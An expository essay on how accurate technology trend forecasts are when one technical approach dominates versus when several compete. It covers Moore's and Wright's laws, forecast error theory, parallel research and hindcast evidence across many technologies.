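# Technology forecasting accuracy when one approach leads and when several compete

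## Paradigms, trajectories and what a forecast can get wrong

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict when a machine, material or technique will appear, how well it will perform, what it will cost and how quickly people will adopt it. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) tentatively dates the modern discipline to a 1945 study of future military technology for the US Army Air Forces. Private firms took up forecasting in the 1960s and 1970s. One of the most common methods is trend extrapolation. The forecaster measures how fast cost or performance has changed and extends that rate into the future, usually as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios.

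Trend forecasting assumes that the future continues the past, and the National Research Council warns that the method may become harder to use once the forces behind a trend change substantially. Those forces seem more likely to change in a field that pursues several technical approaches at once, since a rival may overtake the leading approach or draw away its funding and engineers. Does this make trend forecasts measurably less accurate than in a field that improves one approach step by step?

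Hard disks are an example of a field with one approach. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) describes how firms in magnetic storage spent thirty years pursuing higher areal density, the amount of data that fits on a given area of disk. Car batteries had several competing approaches, and the same paper lists lead–acid, nickel cadmium, fuel cell and lithium ion as candidates for the battery of the future. Anyone forecasting disks at that time had one trend to extend, while anyone forecasting batteries had four and also had to judge which of them would matter.

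### Dosi's paradigms and trajectories

The standard vocabulary comes from the economist Giovanni Dosi, whose *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982) adapted the idea of a paradigm from Thomas Kuhn's work on science. A technological paradigm is a shared approach to a technical problem. It includes the materials, principles and methods engineers use to improve products, and a common view of which problems deserve work and what counts as an improvement. A trajectory is the path of improvement within one paradigm. In microelectronics, for instance, engineers agree on the goal of making circuits smaller, and the density, speed and cost per bit of chips have improved exponentially along that path. *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (Dosi and Nelson, 2009) gives this example and reports similar patterns in nearly every technology whose performance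 anyone has plotted over time.

Dosi and Nelson attribute the narrow paths of technological trajectories to the fact that technical knowledge is cumulative, with each generation of engineers inheriting its problems and tools from the last. If engineers could freely recombine techniques, products should spread out in all directions, because buyers want different things and input prices differ between countries. The cumulative nature of knowledge gives forecasters a reason, beyond the past trend itself, to expect a trend to continue while the paradigm lasts.

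Dosi and Nelson call progress along a trajectory "normal", however large or fast it is, and reserve "radical" for innovations that come with a change of paradigm. Rapid improvement is therefore not in itself a sign of a new paradigm. When the paradigm does change, the quantity worth measuring may change too. Heat loss was a major concern for engineers who built electronics from thermionic valves, but once solid-state components replaced valves, it mattered less and miniaturisation became far more important. A forecaster in the valve era could have extended the heat-loss curve quite accurately and still have missed the growing importance of miniaturisation.

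The theory gives no way to pick the next paradigm. The STEPS Centre's summary of Dosi's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* presents the article as a reply to two simpler accounts, one in which market demand alone drives technical progress and one in which science alone does. In Dosi's account the two interact. Dosi and Nelson add that selection among competing efforts happens largely after the fact. Even within a trajectory, they think forecasts narrow the uncertainty but give neither probabilities nor unbiased estimates of the time and cost of reaching a given point. This is disputed. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) treats falling costs as a random walk with drift, meaning a steady average trend plus random yearly shocks, and a model of that kind does yield probabilities.

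Early in an industry's life, firms try many designs and keep their production flexible. Clark (1985), in *Interaction of design hierarchies*, describes how this diversity gives way to standardisation as particular design approaches achieve dominance. Economists call the outcome a dominant design, meaning a set of core components and a way of fitting them together that most producers share. Drawing on this literature, Sood and colleagues hypothesise that a field with a shared paradigm will see frequent, small improvements. Where no paradigm dominates, research scatters over different measures of performance, and they expect large improvements with long waits between them. If they are right, progress in the scattered field should be harder to extrapolate, because the measured rate depends heavily on whether a large improvement came just before the forecast.

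A field can have a paradigm without a dominant design. Drug research has a common body of knowledge and common ways of searching, but no dominant design. Dosi and Nelson remark that a 1937 Volkswagen Beetle and a modern Ferrari may have more in common than two molecules for the same illness. Counting designs is therefore a poor way to count paradigms. The number of paradigms also depends on how broadly the term is defined. Dosi applies it to technologies such as the semiconductor or the internal combustion engine, while others apply it to the whole complex of technologies around electricity. Within semiconductors, several families of devices have followed one another along the same long trend, and an analyst could call that one approach or several.

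### What "several approaches" can mean

Competing technologies can develop at the same time and affect each other's progress. When Sood and colleagues wrote, display makers were working on liquid crystal, light-emitting diode, plasma and organic light-emitting diode screens. Makers of the older cathode-ray monitors had competed mainly on resolution until liquid crystal screens offered compactness. Sood and colleagues argue that an old technology then has to compete on the new feature as well, which slows its progress on the old one. Forecasters could not have foreseen this change from the past record of cathode-ray resolution.

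In other fields one paradigm succeeds another. Steelmaking, for example, went from the crucible to the Bessemer converter and then to the basic oxygen process. For long stretches such a field looks as if it has a single approach, and a trend fitted during one of those stretches may be very accurate. The trend can fail if there is a structural break, a lasting change in the rate of improvement, when a new process takes over.

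Some methods add to each other. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of trend extrapolation studies, describes a forecast of airliner fuel efficiency that tracked aerodynamics, engine efficiency and weight. Fuel use depends roughly on the product of such factors, so on a logarithmic scale their contributions add. If better engines cut fuel use by 1% a year, aerodynamics by 0.6% and lighter structures by 0.4% (invented figures), the total falls by about 2% a year, and if work on weight stalls, it still falls by about 1.6%. A model in which the components influence one another, fitted to data from 1970 to 2000, predicted the 2016 figure better than an exponential trend or an S-curve fitted to the whole aircraft. One test year is thin evidence, but the case suggests that having many lines of research is no reason to distrust a trend if they all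 contribute to the same product.

Hard disks also fit this description. Their areal density rose partly because of advances in semiconductors, fibre optics and microelectronics, so the standard example of a single approach drew on diverse technologies from other fields.

### Frontier, paradigm or winner

Forecasters also aim at different targets. Some forecast the frontier, which is the best performance or the lowest cost that any paradigm has reached at a given date. Others forecast the progress of one named paradigm, or which paradigm will win. A method can do well at one of these and badly at another.

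Suppose technology A performs at 100 on some scale and improves by 10% a year, while its rival B performs at 20 and improves by 25% a year. A forecaster extends A's trend for twenty years and predicts 673. A does reach 673, so the forecast is perfect for that one paradigm. But B overtook A in the thirteenth year and has reached 1,735, so the forecast is too low for the frontier by a factor of 2.6, and anyone who expected A to win was wrong. If the horizon, the time between making the forecast and the date it refers to, had been ten years, A would still have been ahead and the same trend line would have been right about the frontier too.

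In this example, a newcomer can lift the frontier above the leader's trend line but can never push it below the leader, so extending today's leader tends to give too low a forecast of the frontier unless the leader falls short of its trend. Conversely, if two rivals improve at about the same average rate and overtake each other every few years, the frontier may rise quite smoothly while nobody can say who will lead in a decade.

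Published forecasts do not always make clear what they are predicting. Tsai and colleagues review a 2020 study in which Sevilla and Riedel extended the trend in the best reported quantum computing hardware. Sevilla and Riedel put the chance of a proof-of-concept fault-tolerant machine before 2026 below 5%, but only for superconducting machines. If a different type of hardware reached that stage first, their forecast would remain correct but would mislead a reader who wanted to know when such computers would arrive.

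"Winning" also needs a careful definition. Lithium-ion batteries power electric cars while lead–acid batteries still start petrol cars, and which battery leads depends on whether one measures cost or weight.

### Formulas for extending a trend

Moore's law, in its general form, makes improvement depend on time alone:

y(t) = a · e^(b·t)

Here y is performance or cost after t years, a is the starting value, and b is the drift, meaning the average yearly change in the logarithm of y. For costs, b is negative. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on leading chips had doubled about every year since 1959. Ten years later he revised this to every two years. Farmer and Lafond generalize the pattern to the costs of many technologies, which fall exponentially, each at its own rate.

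Sood and colleagues point out that performance grows about 100-fold in a decade if it doubles every 18 months, but more than 1,000-fold if it doubles every year. They also object that a "law" with no fixed slope can fit almost any straight line after the event. Chip makers invested heavily to keep up with Moore's law, so the forecast may have helped to make itself come true. This effect is presumably strongest when a whole industry shares one paradigm and one target.

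Wright's law makes cost depend on experience. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed, from data on aircraft manufacturing, that

p = α · X^β

where p is the cost of one unit, X is the number of units that producers have made so far, and α and β are constants for each technology, with β negative. Every doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^β. If β is −0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%. A young rival with little production behind it can double its total quickly, so under Wright's law it may get cheaper much faster than an established technology with the same β.

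Wright's law and Moore's law are often equivalent. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, substituting it into Wright's formula gives Moore's formula with b = β·g. This probably explains much of why errors from the two laws usually have the same sign and a similar size in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2018). The laws' forecasts diverge when production suddenly speeds up or slows down.

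The S-curve adds a ceiling. Its most common form is the logistic curve:

y(t) = L / (1 + a · e^(−b·t))

L is the upper limit of performance, b sets how steeply the curve rises, and a sets its position in time. Progress starts slowly, is fastest at half of L, and then fades. The formula suits the idea that each paradigm runs into its own limits. But the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, as LessWrong's *Technological forecasting* notes. The logistic curve equals its early exponential multiplied by (1 − y/L). At 5% of L the two differ by 5%, which ordinary noise in the data will hide. At half of L the exponential is twice as high as the logistic curve. So the data tend to reveal the limit only when it is near, and they contain no information about whether another paradigm will then carry the frontier past it.

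### Error, bias and calibration

Costs can change by factors of ten or more, so forecasters usually measure error as the natural logarithm of the forecast minus the natural logarithm of the outcome. A forecast of twice the true value then has an error of +0.69 and a forecast of half the true value has an error of −0.69, so the two count as equally large errors.

Suppose a forecaster predicts that four products will each cost $100 in ten years and gives a 90% range of $70 to $140 for each.

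| Actual cost | Logarithmic error | Inside the range? |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | +0.69 | No |
| $80 | +0.22 | Yes |
| $100 | 0 | Yes |
| $125 | −0.22 | Yes |

Ignoring the signs, the average error is 0.28, so a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.3. Bias is the average with the signs left in, and here it is +0.17, meaning the forecasts were about 19% too high overall. Large errors in both directions may cancel and leave no bias. Bias is more worrying for planners because collecting more forecasts does not average it away. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford thesis on the energy transition, reports that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for replacing fossil fuels.

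Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster's 90% ranges should contain the outcome nine times in ten, and these contained three of four outcomes. That is not yet evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least once in four tries about 34% of the time. If only 75 of 100 outcomes fell inside, the ranges would clearly be too narrow. Ranges can also be too wide. Tsai and colleagues describe a forecast of the number of transistors on processors in which every outcome from 2014 to 2018 fell inside the predicted range. That is reassuring, but any forecast with wide enough ranges would have had the same result.

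Judging calibration therefore takes many forecasts, and waiting decades for them is impractical. Researchers instead use hindcasts, in which a method forecasts past years using only earlier data. Such tests are uncommon. Of the 327 papers that Tsai and colleagues read in full, 25 met their requirements, which included testing the method on data it had not already used.

Rival paradigms could make a forecast's ranges poorly calibrated even where the average error stays modest. Forecasters often set the width of a range by how much a trajectory's growth has varied. For technology A in the earlier example, which grew by exactly 10% every year, that width would be almost zero. The range would contain A's actual value in all twenty years but miss the frontier in every year from the thirteenth on.

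## What statistical theory predicts

Judging how much a rival such as technology B adds to the error of a trend forecast requires knowing how large that error should be when nothing unusual happens.

### The error when the drift stays constant

Farmer and Lafond derive this error from their random walk with drift. Let c(t) be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year t. Then

c(t) = c(t−1) + b + n(t)

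where b is the drift and n(t) is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K, independent of the shocks in other years. Shocks are permanent in this model. If a cheaper raw material cuts costs by 10% one year, later improvements start from the lower level. The more traditional method fits a straight line through the logarithms and treats each year's deviation as temporary, so that cost always returns to the line. In the random walk, errors grow with the horizon even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

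In practice the forecaster has to estimate the drift, and Farmer and Lafond do so by averaging the last m yearly changes. The years in between cancel out of this average, which leaves the latest value minus the value m years earlier, divided by m. Call this estimate b̂. The forecast for τ years ahead is c(t) + b̂τ, and its error (forecast minus outcome) is

error = τ(b̂ − b) − (sum of the next τ shocks)

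The sum of future shocks has variance τK², because the variances of independent shocks add. The estimate b̂ misses b by the average of the m past shocks, which has variance K²/m, and multiplying that miss by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets represents the noise that will accumulate between now and the target date, which more past data cannot reduce. The τ²/m represents the error from estimating the slope imperfectly. A slightly wrong slope adds little error over two years but a lot over twenty, and it becomes the larger source of error once the horizon is longer than the record.

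Suppose K = 0.1, so that a typical shock moves cost by about 10%, and m = 15 years of data. (These values and the others worked out below are illustrations and do not come from data.) At a horizon of ten years the variance is 0.01 × (10 + 100/15) = 0.167. The standard deviation is 0.41, and e^0.41 = 1.50, so roughly two thirds of outcomes should lie between the forecast divided by 1.5 and the forecast times 1.5. This factor, the typical error factor, rises from 1.50 at ten years to 1.98 at twenty.

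The length of the record matters a good deal at long horizons. The twenty-year factor would be 2.72 with only five years of data and 1.56 with an unlimited record. Because a new paradigm has a short record, the forecaster can estimate its slope less precisely. A field with several young approaches should therefore be harder to extrapolate than a field with one old approach, even if none of them displaces another.

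Farmer and Lafond refine the formula in two ways. First, they account for the forecaster having to estimate K, which raises the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², by a factor of (m−1)/(m−3). The increase is 17% for m = 15 and 100% for m = 5. Second, they add a parameter θ, the fraction of one year's shock that recurs in the next year, because shocks tend to persist. When they tested the formula on 53 technologies, θ = 0.63 matched the forecast errors best. In the illustration, persistence of that size raises the typical error factor from 1.50 to 1.73 at ten years and from 1.98 to 2.5 at twenty.

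### Adding a possible change of paradigm

These predictions assume constant drift. Farmer and Lafond do not model structural breaks, although their data contain some. They note in a footnote that if the drift varies, squared errors can easily grow faster than τ². A simple extension of the formula shows how this happens.

Suppose that at most one change of paradigm occurs, that it arrives at random at a rate of λ a year, and that it shifts the drift permanently by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation s. A change that arrives t years after the forecast has τ − t years left in which to act, so a shift of size δ moves the outcome by δ(τ − t). Squaring this and averaging over all possible arrival dates gives

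extra variance = s² ∫₀^τ λe^(−λt) (τ − t)² dt = s²[τ² − 2τ/λ + 2(1 − e^(−λτ))/λ²]

When λτ is small, the extra variance is close to s²λτ³/3. It grows with the cube of the horizon because a longer horizon gives the change more time to occur and its effect more time to build up. If changes keep occurring at the same rate, each with its own independent shift, the extra variance is exactly s²λτ³/3 at every horizon.

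With λ = 0.05, the average wait is twenty years. With s = 0.1, a technology's cost that was falling by about 10% a year might then stop falling or start to fall by nearly 20% a year. The typical error factors, with the same K and m as before, are as follows.

| Horizon | Constant drift | Constant drift, persistent shocks (θ = 0.63) | Possible paradigm change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.21 | 1.27 | 1.22 |
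| 10 years | 1.50 | 1.73 | 1.75 |
| 20 years | 1.98 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

The risk of a paradigm change hardly matters at three years, but from about the eleventh year it contributes more variance than everything in the original formula. In the ten-year row, persistent shocks within one paradigm and a possible change of paradigm give almost the same error, so it may be impossible to distinguish the two explanations using ten-year forecasts. Longer forecasts could distinguish them, but those have the least data.

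The typical error also combines two cases. In the illustration, there is a 37% chance that no change arrives within twenty years, in which case the error factor is still 1.98. If a change does arrive, the factor is about 4.3. A forecaster who computes 95% ranges from the original formula will make them too narrow. If the shifts follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, these ranges contain the outcome about 87% of the time at ten years and 78% at twenty.

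These results depend more on the invented value of s, the size of the shifts, than on that of λ, their frequency. Doubling λ raises the twenty-year factor from 3.4 to 4.4, while doubling s raises it to 8.7. A field could therefore go through many changes of paradigm and stay close to its trend if each new paradigm improved at about the old rate. Hard evidence on s would be more useful than a count of paradigm changes.

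The assumption that shifts average zero is also doubtful. Firms usually adopt a new paradigm because they expect it to be better, so the frontier's cost may tend to fall faster after a change. If the average shift were −0.05 a year, the twenty-year cost forecast would be too high by a factor of about 1.44 on average, as well as less precise.

However, drifts can also change without any rival. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) forecasts the components of solar and wind costs separately and then combines them. The median forecast for solar falls roughly exponentially to about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. The decline in wind costs slows, reaching $43 in 2050 and approaching a floor of about $35, because balance-of-system costs (broadly, everything except the turbine) show no long-term decline. As turbines get cheaper, these costs make up more of the total. An analyst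 who estimated s from past changes in drift would count slowdowns like this one along with changes of paradigm, and would overstate the danger from rivals.

### The best of several rivals

Competition also has an effect in the opposite direction. Suppose n approaches compete from the start with the same forecast, and their outcomes on a logarithmic scale are independent and normally distributed around it with standard deviation σ. The frontier is the best of these outcomes, so it falls short of the forecast only if every approach does. The probability of this is 1 in 4 for two approaches, 1 in 32 for five and about 1 in 1,000 for ten.

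The frontier should therefore be higher than the forecast for any single approach, and it should vary less. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives simple formulas for the expected value and spread of the largest of n normal draws. The last three columns of the table apply these formulas to the earlier illustration at twenty years, where σ = 0.68, with performance in place of cost.

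| Rival approaches | Best, above any single one | Spread of the best | One-line forecast too low by | Typical error factor after correction | Chance of naming the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00σ | 1.0× | 1.98 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.83σ | 1.5× | 1.76 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.67σ | 2.2× | 1.58 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.59σ | 2.9× | 1.49 | 10% |

A forecaster who knows that five approaches are competing, and adds 1.16σ to the forecast, can predict the frontier more accurately than a forecaster in a field with one approach. But if the forecaster extends one line and ignores the other four, the bias outweighs the benefit of the smaller spread, and the typical error factor rises to 2.5. With two approaches, the bias and the smaller spread cancel exactly, so the error factor stays at 1.98, the same as with one approach. Each additional approach raises the expected best by less,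 and going from ten approaches to a thousand raises it only from 1.54σ to about 3.2σ.

Each additional rival makes it harder to predict which technology will win. The winner can also remain uncertain for a long time when the rivals' drifts are quite different. Farmer and Lafond compare solar modules, whose price has fallen by about 10% a year, with a hypothetical competitor that costs a third as much and has no trend. The trend lines cross after about 11 years, when solar has a 50% chance of being cheaper, however noisy the competitor's cost is. If both technologies are equally noisy, their formula gives solar only about a 71% chance of being cheaper after twenty years.

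Whether theory predicts that a one-line forecast will be too low depends on how the forecaster chose the line. Suppose five approaches started level fifteen years ago with the same true drift, and K is again 0.1. The one now in the lead got there by luck, which has inflated its measured drift by about three percentage points a year. Extending its trend for twenty years overestimates the frontier by a factor of 1.44 on average, while extending the trend of an approach picked at random underestimates it by a factor of 2. If the leader has a rival like technology B, extending the leader's trend again underestimates the frontier. To know the direction of the bias, a forecaster therefore has to judge how much of the leader's record was luck, which is seldom clear from a short record.

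The results so far also assume a normal distribution, which makes very large surprises rare. If outcomes on the logarithmic scale have a longer upper tail, the frontier need not become more predictable as rivals are added. With an exponential distribution, for example, the spread of the best result rises from 1.00σ for one approach to 1.12σ for two and 1.21σ for five. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of heavy tails in their forecast errors, but their 53 technologies had all improved measurably, and outcomes for a completely new idea may have a longer tail.

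Even when payoffs are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed, σ can be so large that the best result stays unpredictable in absolute terms. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, notes that the top tenth of innovations earn between 48% and 93% of the profits in the samples that economists have studied. To imitate this, he generated forty sets of 100 payoffs from a lognormal distribution. The largest payoff in a set ranged from $58,010 to $1,065,124, against an average payoff of $7,032. With 100 options, each set was almost certain to include a large success, but the size of that success varied by a factor of 18.

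### Rivals that resemble each other

Independence is probably the weakest assumption in the best-of-n argument. Rival approaches use the same suppliers, draw on the same science and suffer in the same recessions. Let ρ be the correlation between any two approaches, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that they rise and fall together. The expected advantage of the best over a single approach then shrinks by a factor of √(1−ρ). The spread of the best becomes

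σ√(ρ + (1−ρ)v²)

where v is the spread in the table above, in units of σ. With ρ = 0.5 and five approaches, the best is only 0.82σ above a single one, and its spread is 0.85σ instead of 0.67σ. However many approaches there are, the spread cannot fall below σ√ρ, or 0.71σ here, because the shared shocks hit all of them.

Competition may make the approaches more alike. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) models two teams that each choose a project from a range of possibilities. Neighbouring projects tend to succeed or fail together, and unusual ones cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the team that produces it takes the whole reward. If one team chooses a project less like the other's, the other team is more likely to succeed when the first fails. Society gains from this but the first team does not, so both teams choose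 projects closer to the middle of the range than is best for society.

In this model, rivals also have a reason to take risks. Suppose a team faces several rivals, and each rival's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. A team that could choose the same range does better with a project whose result will lie between 3 and 6, because the extra high results win the prize and the extra low ones would mostly have lost anyway. Choosing riskier projects makes σ larger for each approach.

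If Dasgupta and Maskin are right, a count of competing teams overstates the number of independent chances, and each chance is more uncertain than it would be without the race. Both effects make the frontier less predictable than the table suggests. Their results depend on a winner-takes-all reward, which fits patents and scientific priority better than markets like batteries, where several technologies can each hold a profitable niche. They also mention an exception in basic research, where there is sometimes only one right way to solve a problem, so the success of one approach means the failure of the others. This negative correlation makes the frontier more predictable. For two exactly opposed approaches, the spread of the best would fall to 0.60σ, about the same as for ten independent ones.

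### One budget split among rivals

The best-of-n argument also assumes that adding a competing approach doesn't slow the others. This may be roughly right if the new approach brings in new money and engineers. If it takes them from the others, each approach advances more slowly.

Wright's law gives a rough estimate of the loss from splitting production among several approaches. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20%, and five young approaches share the production that would otherwise have gone to one. Each gets about a fifth of the experience, so its cost is higher by a factor of 5^0.32, or 1.67. In the earlier illustration, choosing the best of five improves the expected result by a factor of 1.61 at ten years and 2.21 at twenty. The field therefore does slightly worse with five approaches than with one at ten years, but better at twenty. The loss is smaller if the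 approaches already have plenty of experience, because new production then has little effect on their costs.

Forecasts can be wrong for reasons other than noise when a field's budget becomes more or less divided. A trend from years when one approach had the whole budget will be too optimistic for each approach that shares the budget later, while a trend from a divided field will be too pessimistic if the field settles on one approach.

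Way, Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, study how an investor should divide money between two technologies when costs follow Wright's law with random shocks. In an ordinary financial portfolio, buying more of a share does not make the company better, and spreading money around reduces risk. With technologies, investment itself lowers the cost, which favours concentration. Way and colleagues find three kinds of outcome:

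- One technology is so much better that it deserves nearly all the money.
- A balanced mix is best.
- Two very different allocations are about equally good, each favouring a different technology.

In the last case, a small change in expected demand, for example, can abruptly shift the best allocation from one technology to the other. If real investors behave at all like this, the trends of both technologies would break at the same time, when the money moves, and there would have been little sign of it in the past data for either.

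Way and colleagues also discuss an older result by the economist Brian Arthur (1989). In Arthur's model, a worse technology that happens to attract more early users gains experience, which attracts further users, until the better technology can no longer catch up. Because early luck decides the winner permanently, the winner is very hard to forecast at the start but quite easy to forecast later. The frontier may also be worse than the best-of-n argument predicts, since the field does not always settle on its best approach.

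These models are theoretical. Way and colleagues leave out spillovers, where experience with one technology improves another, and the size of these can be hard to determine in practice. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) examine electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water and come in several competing variants. They vary the assumption about learning, from experience shared across all variants and regions to experience confined to each one, and find that plausible choices produce widely different cost paths. They recommend running several learning models side by side, which implies that we cannot yet tell from the data how much experience with one variant helps the others.

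### Nelson's case for parallel research

A single organisation can also run rival approaches on purpose. The best-known argument for this comes from Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) asked how many competing projects the Air Force should run in the early, cheap stages of a development programme. He published a fuller version in 1961 with a numerical example about a new fighter aircraft, and Scherer reconstructs that example.

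A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4 the design is good and needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. When the Air Force builds several prototypes at once, it develops a good one if any of them is good.

With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million, and the expected time is 58 months. With two, the chance that at least one is good rises to 0.64, the expected cost falls to $88 million, and the expected time falls to 50.8 months. Further prototypes save time but raise the expected cost, and Nelson found that three were best if each month of delay costs $1 million.

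Scherer objects that Nelson compared parallel projects only with a single project and left out the option of trying designs one after another. The Air Force could build one prototype, drop it if it is poor, and build another, up to three times. The expected cost is then $80.4 million, less than for any of the parallel plans, but the expected time is 65.7 months.

The same numbers show how the choice affects forecasts of the completion date.

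| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Standard deviation of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0m | 58.0 months | 14.7 months |
| Two in parallel | $88.0m | 50.8 months | 14.4 months |
| Three in parallel | $90.8m | 46.5 months | 12.3 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4m | 65.7 months | 26.9 months |

Trying designs one after another makes the date much less predictable, because each failure adds a delay. Parallel work makes it somewhat more predictable, although a second prototype barely helps and it takes five to reduce the standard deviation to 8 months. These figures assume that the designs are independent, that a test reveals a design's quality perfectly, and that the Air Force knows the probabilities. The last assumption is strong. Ellerman (2003), in *Parallel Experimentation and Evolutionary Analogies*, argues that people choose parallel work mainly when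 they do not know the probabilities and have only conflicting hunches. A second approach may still be wise then, but nobody can calculate how much more predictable it makes the date.

Nelson's example of success was the atomic bomb project. According to Scherer, US authorities at first supported five ways of producing the fissionable material and took four of them into production. The apparent ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the two favourites were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge. The authorities cancelled the centrifuge plant in November 1942, while gaseous diffusion, combined with electromagnetic separation, produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. It was much safer to forecast that some method would work than to forecast which one would.

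Rivals can also learn from each other. Ellerman describes parallel work as most useful when the groups compare results and share discoveries, so that one group's success helps them all improve. Scherer agrees that such exchange strengthens the case for parallel work, whereas lessons available only after a project ends strengthen the case for running projects one at a time. Exchange also has a drawback for forecasters, because approaches that copy each other's successes become more strongly correlated.

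Nelson's conditions for parallel work make it hard to measure how rivals affect forecasts. He recommends parallel work most clearly when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. If firms and governments follow this advice, fields with many approaches will tend to have a large σ. Their forecasts could then be worse than those in single-approach fields even if every additional rival made the frontier easier to predict.

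## Trend forecasts tested on many technologies

Theory does not determine how often real trends change or by how much. The best evidence on both comes from hindcasts covering many technologies.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six forecasting formulas on yearly cost and production data for 62 products, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and beer. Each series covered 10 to 39 years. For every year in a series, they fitted the formulas to the earlier data, forecast the cost in all later years and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. The formulas were Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, Goddard's law, a combination of Wright's and Goddard's laws, and a combination of Wright's and Moore's. In Goddard's law, cost depends on the current year's production, and so on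 economies of scale.

The combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. The other five formulas performed similarly over 37,745 forecast errors. The errors were measured in base-10 logarithms, and the analysis used their square roots because these grow almost linearly with the forecast horizon. The square root starts between 0.16 and 0.19 and rises by about 0.025 for each year ahead, so a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind and slightly further behind at long horizons.

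Forecast accuracy differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The easiest technologies to forecast included beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium, which all change slowly. The number of competing approaches may be one reason some technologies are more predictable than others, but Nagy and colleagues did not record it.

### Errors compared with the theory

Farmer and Lafond tested the error formula K²(τ + τ²/m). Nagy and colleagues had started each forecast from the fitted line. Farmer and Lafond started from the latest cost, which made short-range forecasts more accurate. They estimated the drift from only five yearly changes, so that even short series could supply many tests. This gave 8,212 forecasts for 53 technologies, 6,391 of them at horizons of up to twenty years. To pool products as different as transistors and milk, they divided each error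 by the K estimated for that technology at that date. Because the forecasts overlap, their errors are correlated, so Farmer and Lafond also simulated thousands of artificial datasets with the same structure to see what chance alone would produce.

The squared errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond therefore needed the persistence parameter θ, and a value of 0.63 fitted the errors at almost every horizon. However, when they estimated θ from the cost series themselves, the average was only about 0.25, which their tests rejected as too low to explain the errors. Farmer and Lafond point out that such short series give poor estimates of θ. Changes in drift could also explain the gap.

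The two explanations should affect forecast error differently as the horizon grows. The table shows how much each would multiply the expected squared error when the drift is estimated from five changes. The paradigm-change column uses the invented values from the previous section, where the drift shifts about once in twenty years.

| Horizon | Persistent shocks (θ = 0.63) | Possible paradigm change |
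|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.5× | 1.1× |
| 10 years | 1.7× | 1.5× |
| 20 years | 1.7× | 2.1× |

Persistence raises the errors by a nearly constant factor after the first few years. The actual errors stayed roughly parallel to that prediction out to twenty years, which favours persistence.

A second test also suggests that drifts don't change often. When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 16, forecast errors shrank about as much as they should if the drift were constant. If drifts changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. The test could include only the longer series, so it is weaker evidence about young technologies.

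Farmer and Lafond conclude that structural breaks happen but are too small or too rare to make trends useless for forecasting. Their evidence is that the forecasts still work, even though the model leaves out breaks and the breaks in the data affect the measured errors. The conclusion seems right for the average technology in their sample.

Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to eleven years ahead, but longer forecasts were slightly too optimistic, as progress tended to be slower than the trend. If new paradigms regularly lifted the frontier above the old trend, these forecasts should have been too pessimistic.

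### Faster improvement comes with more noise

Technologies that improve quickly also improve erratically. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found

K = 0.02 − 0.76μ

where μ is the drift, which is negative when costs fall. The fit explains 87% of the variation in K (R² = 0.87). Much of that comes from five series with very fast improvement: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. The costs of the other 48 fell by no more than about 12% a year. A fit on logarithmic scales, which gives the extreme cases less influence, still explains 73%.

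The relation also applies to forecasts of dates, because dividing a logarithmic error by the drift shows how many years early or late the technology reaches a given cost. For ten-year forecasts from fifteen yearly changes, with independent shocks, the fitted line implies the following.

| Drift | K | Typical error factor in cost | Typical error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.058 | 1.27 | 4.7 years |
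| −0.10 | 0.096 | 1.48 | 3.9 years |
| −0.50 | 0.40 | 5.1 | 3.3 years |

When a technology's cost is falling very fast, a forecaster may be wrong about the cost in a given year by a factor of five and still predict to within three or four years when it will reach a given cost. So whether fast-improving technologies are less predictable depends on whether one is forecasting costs or dates.

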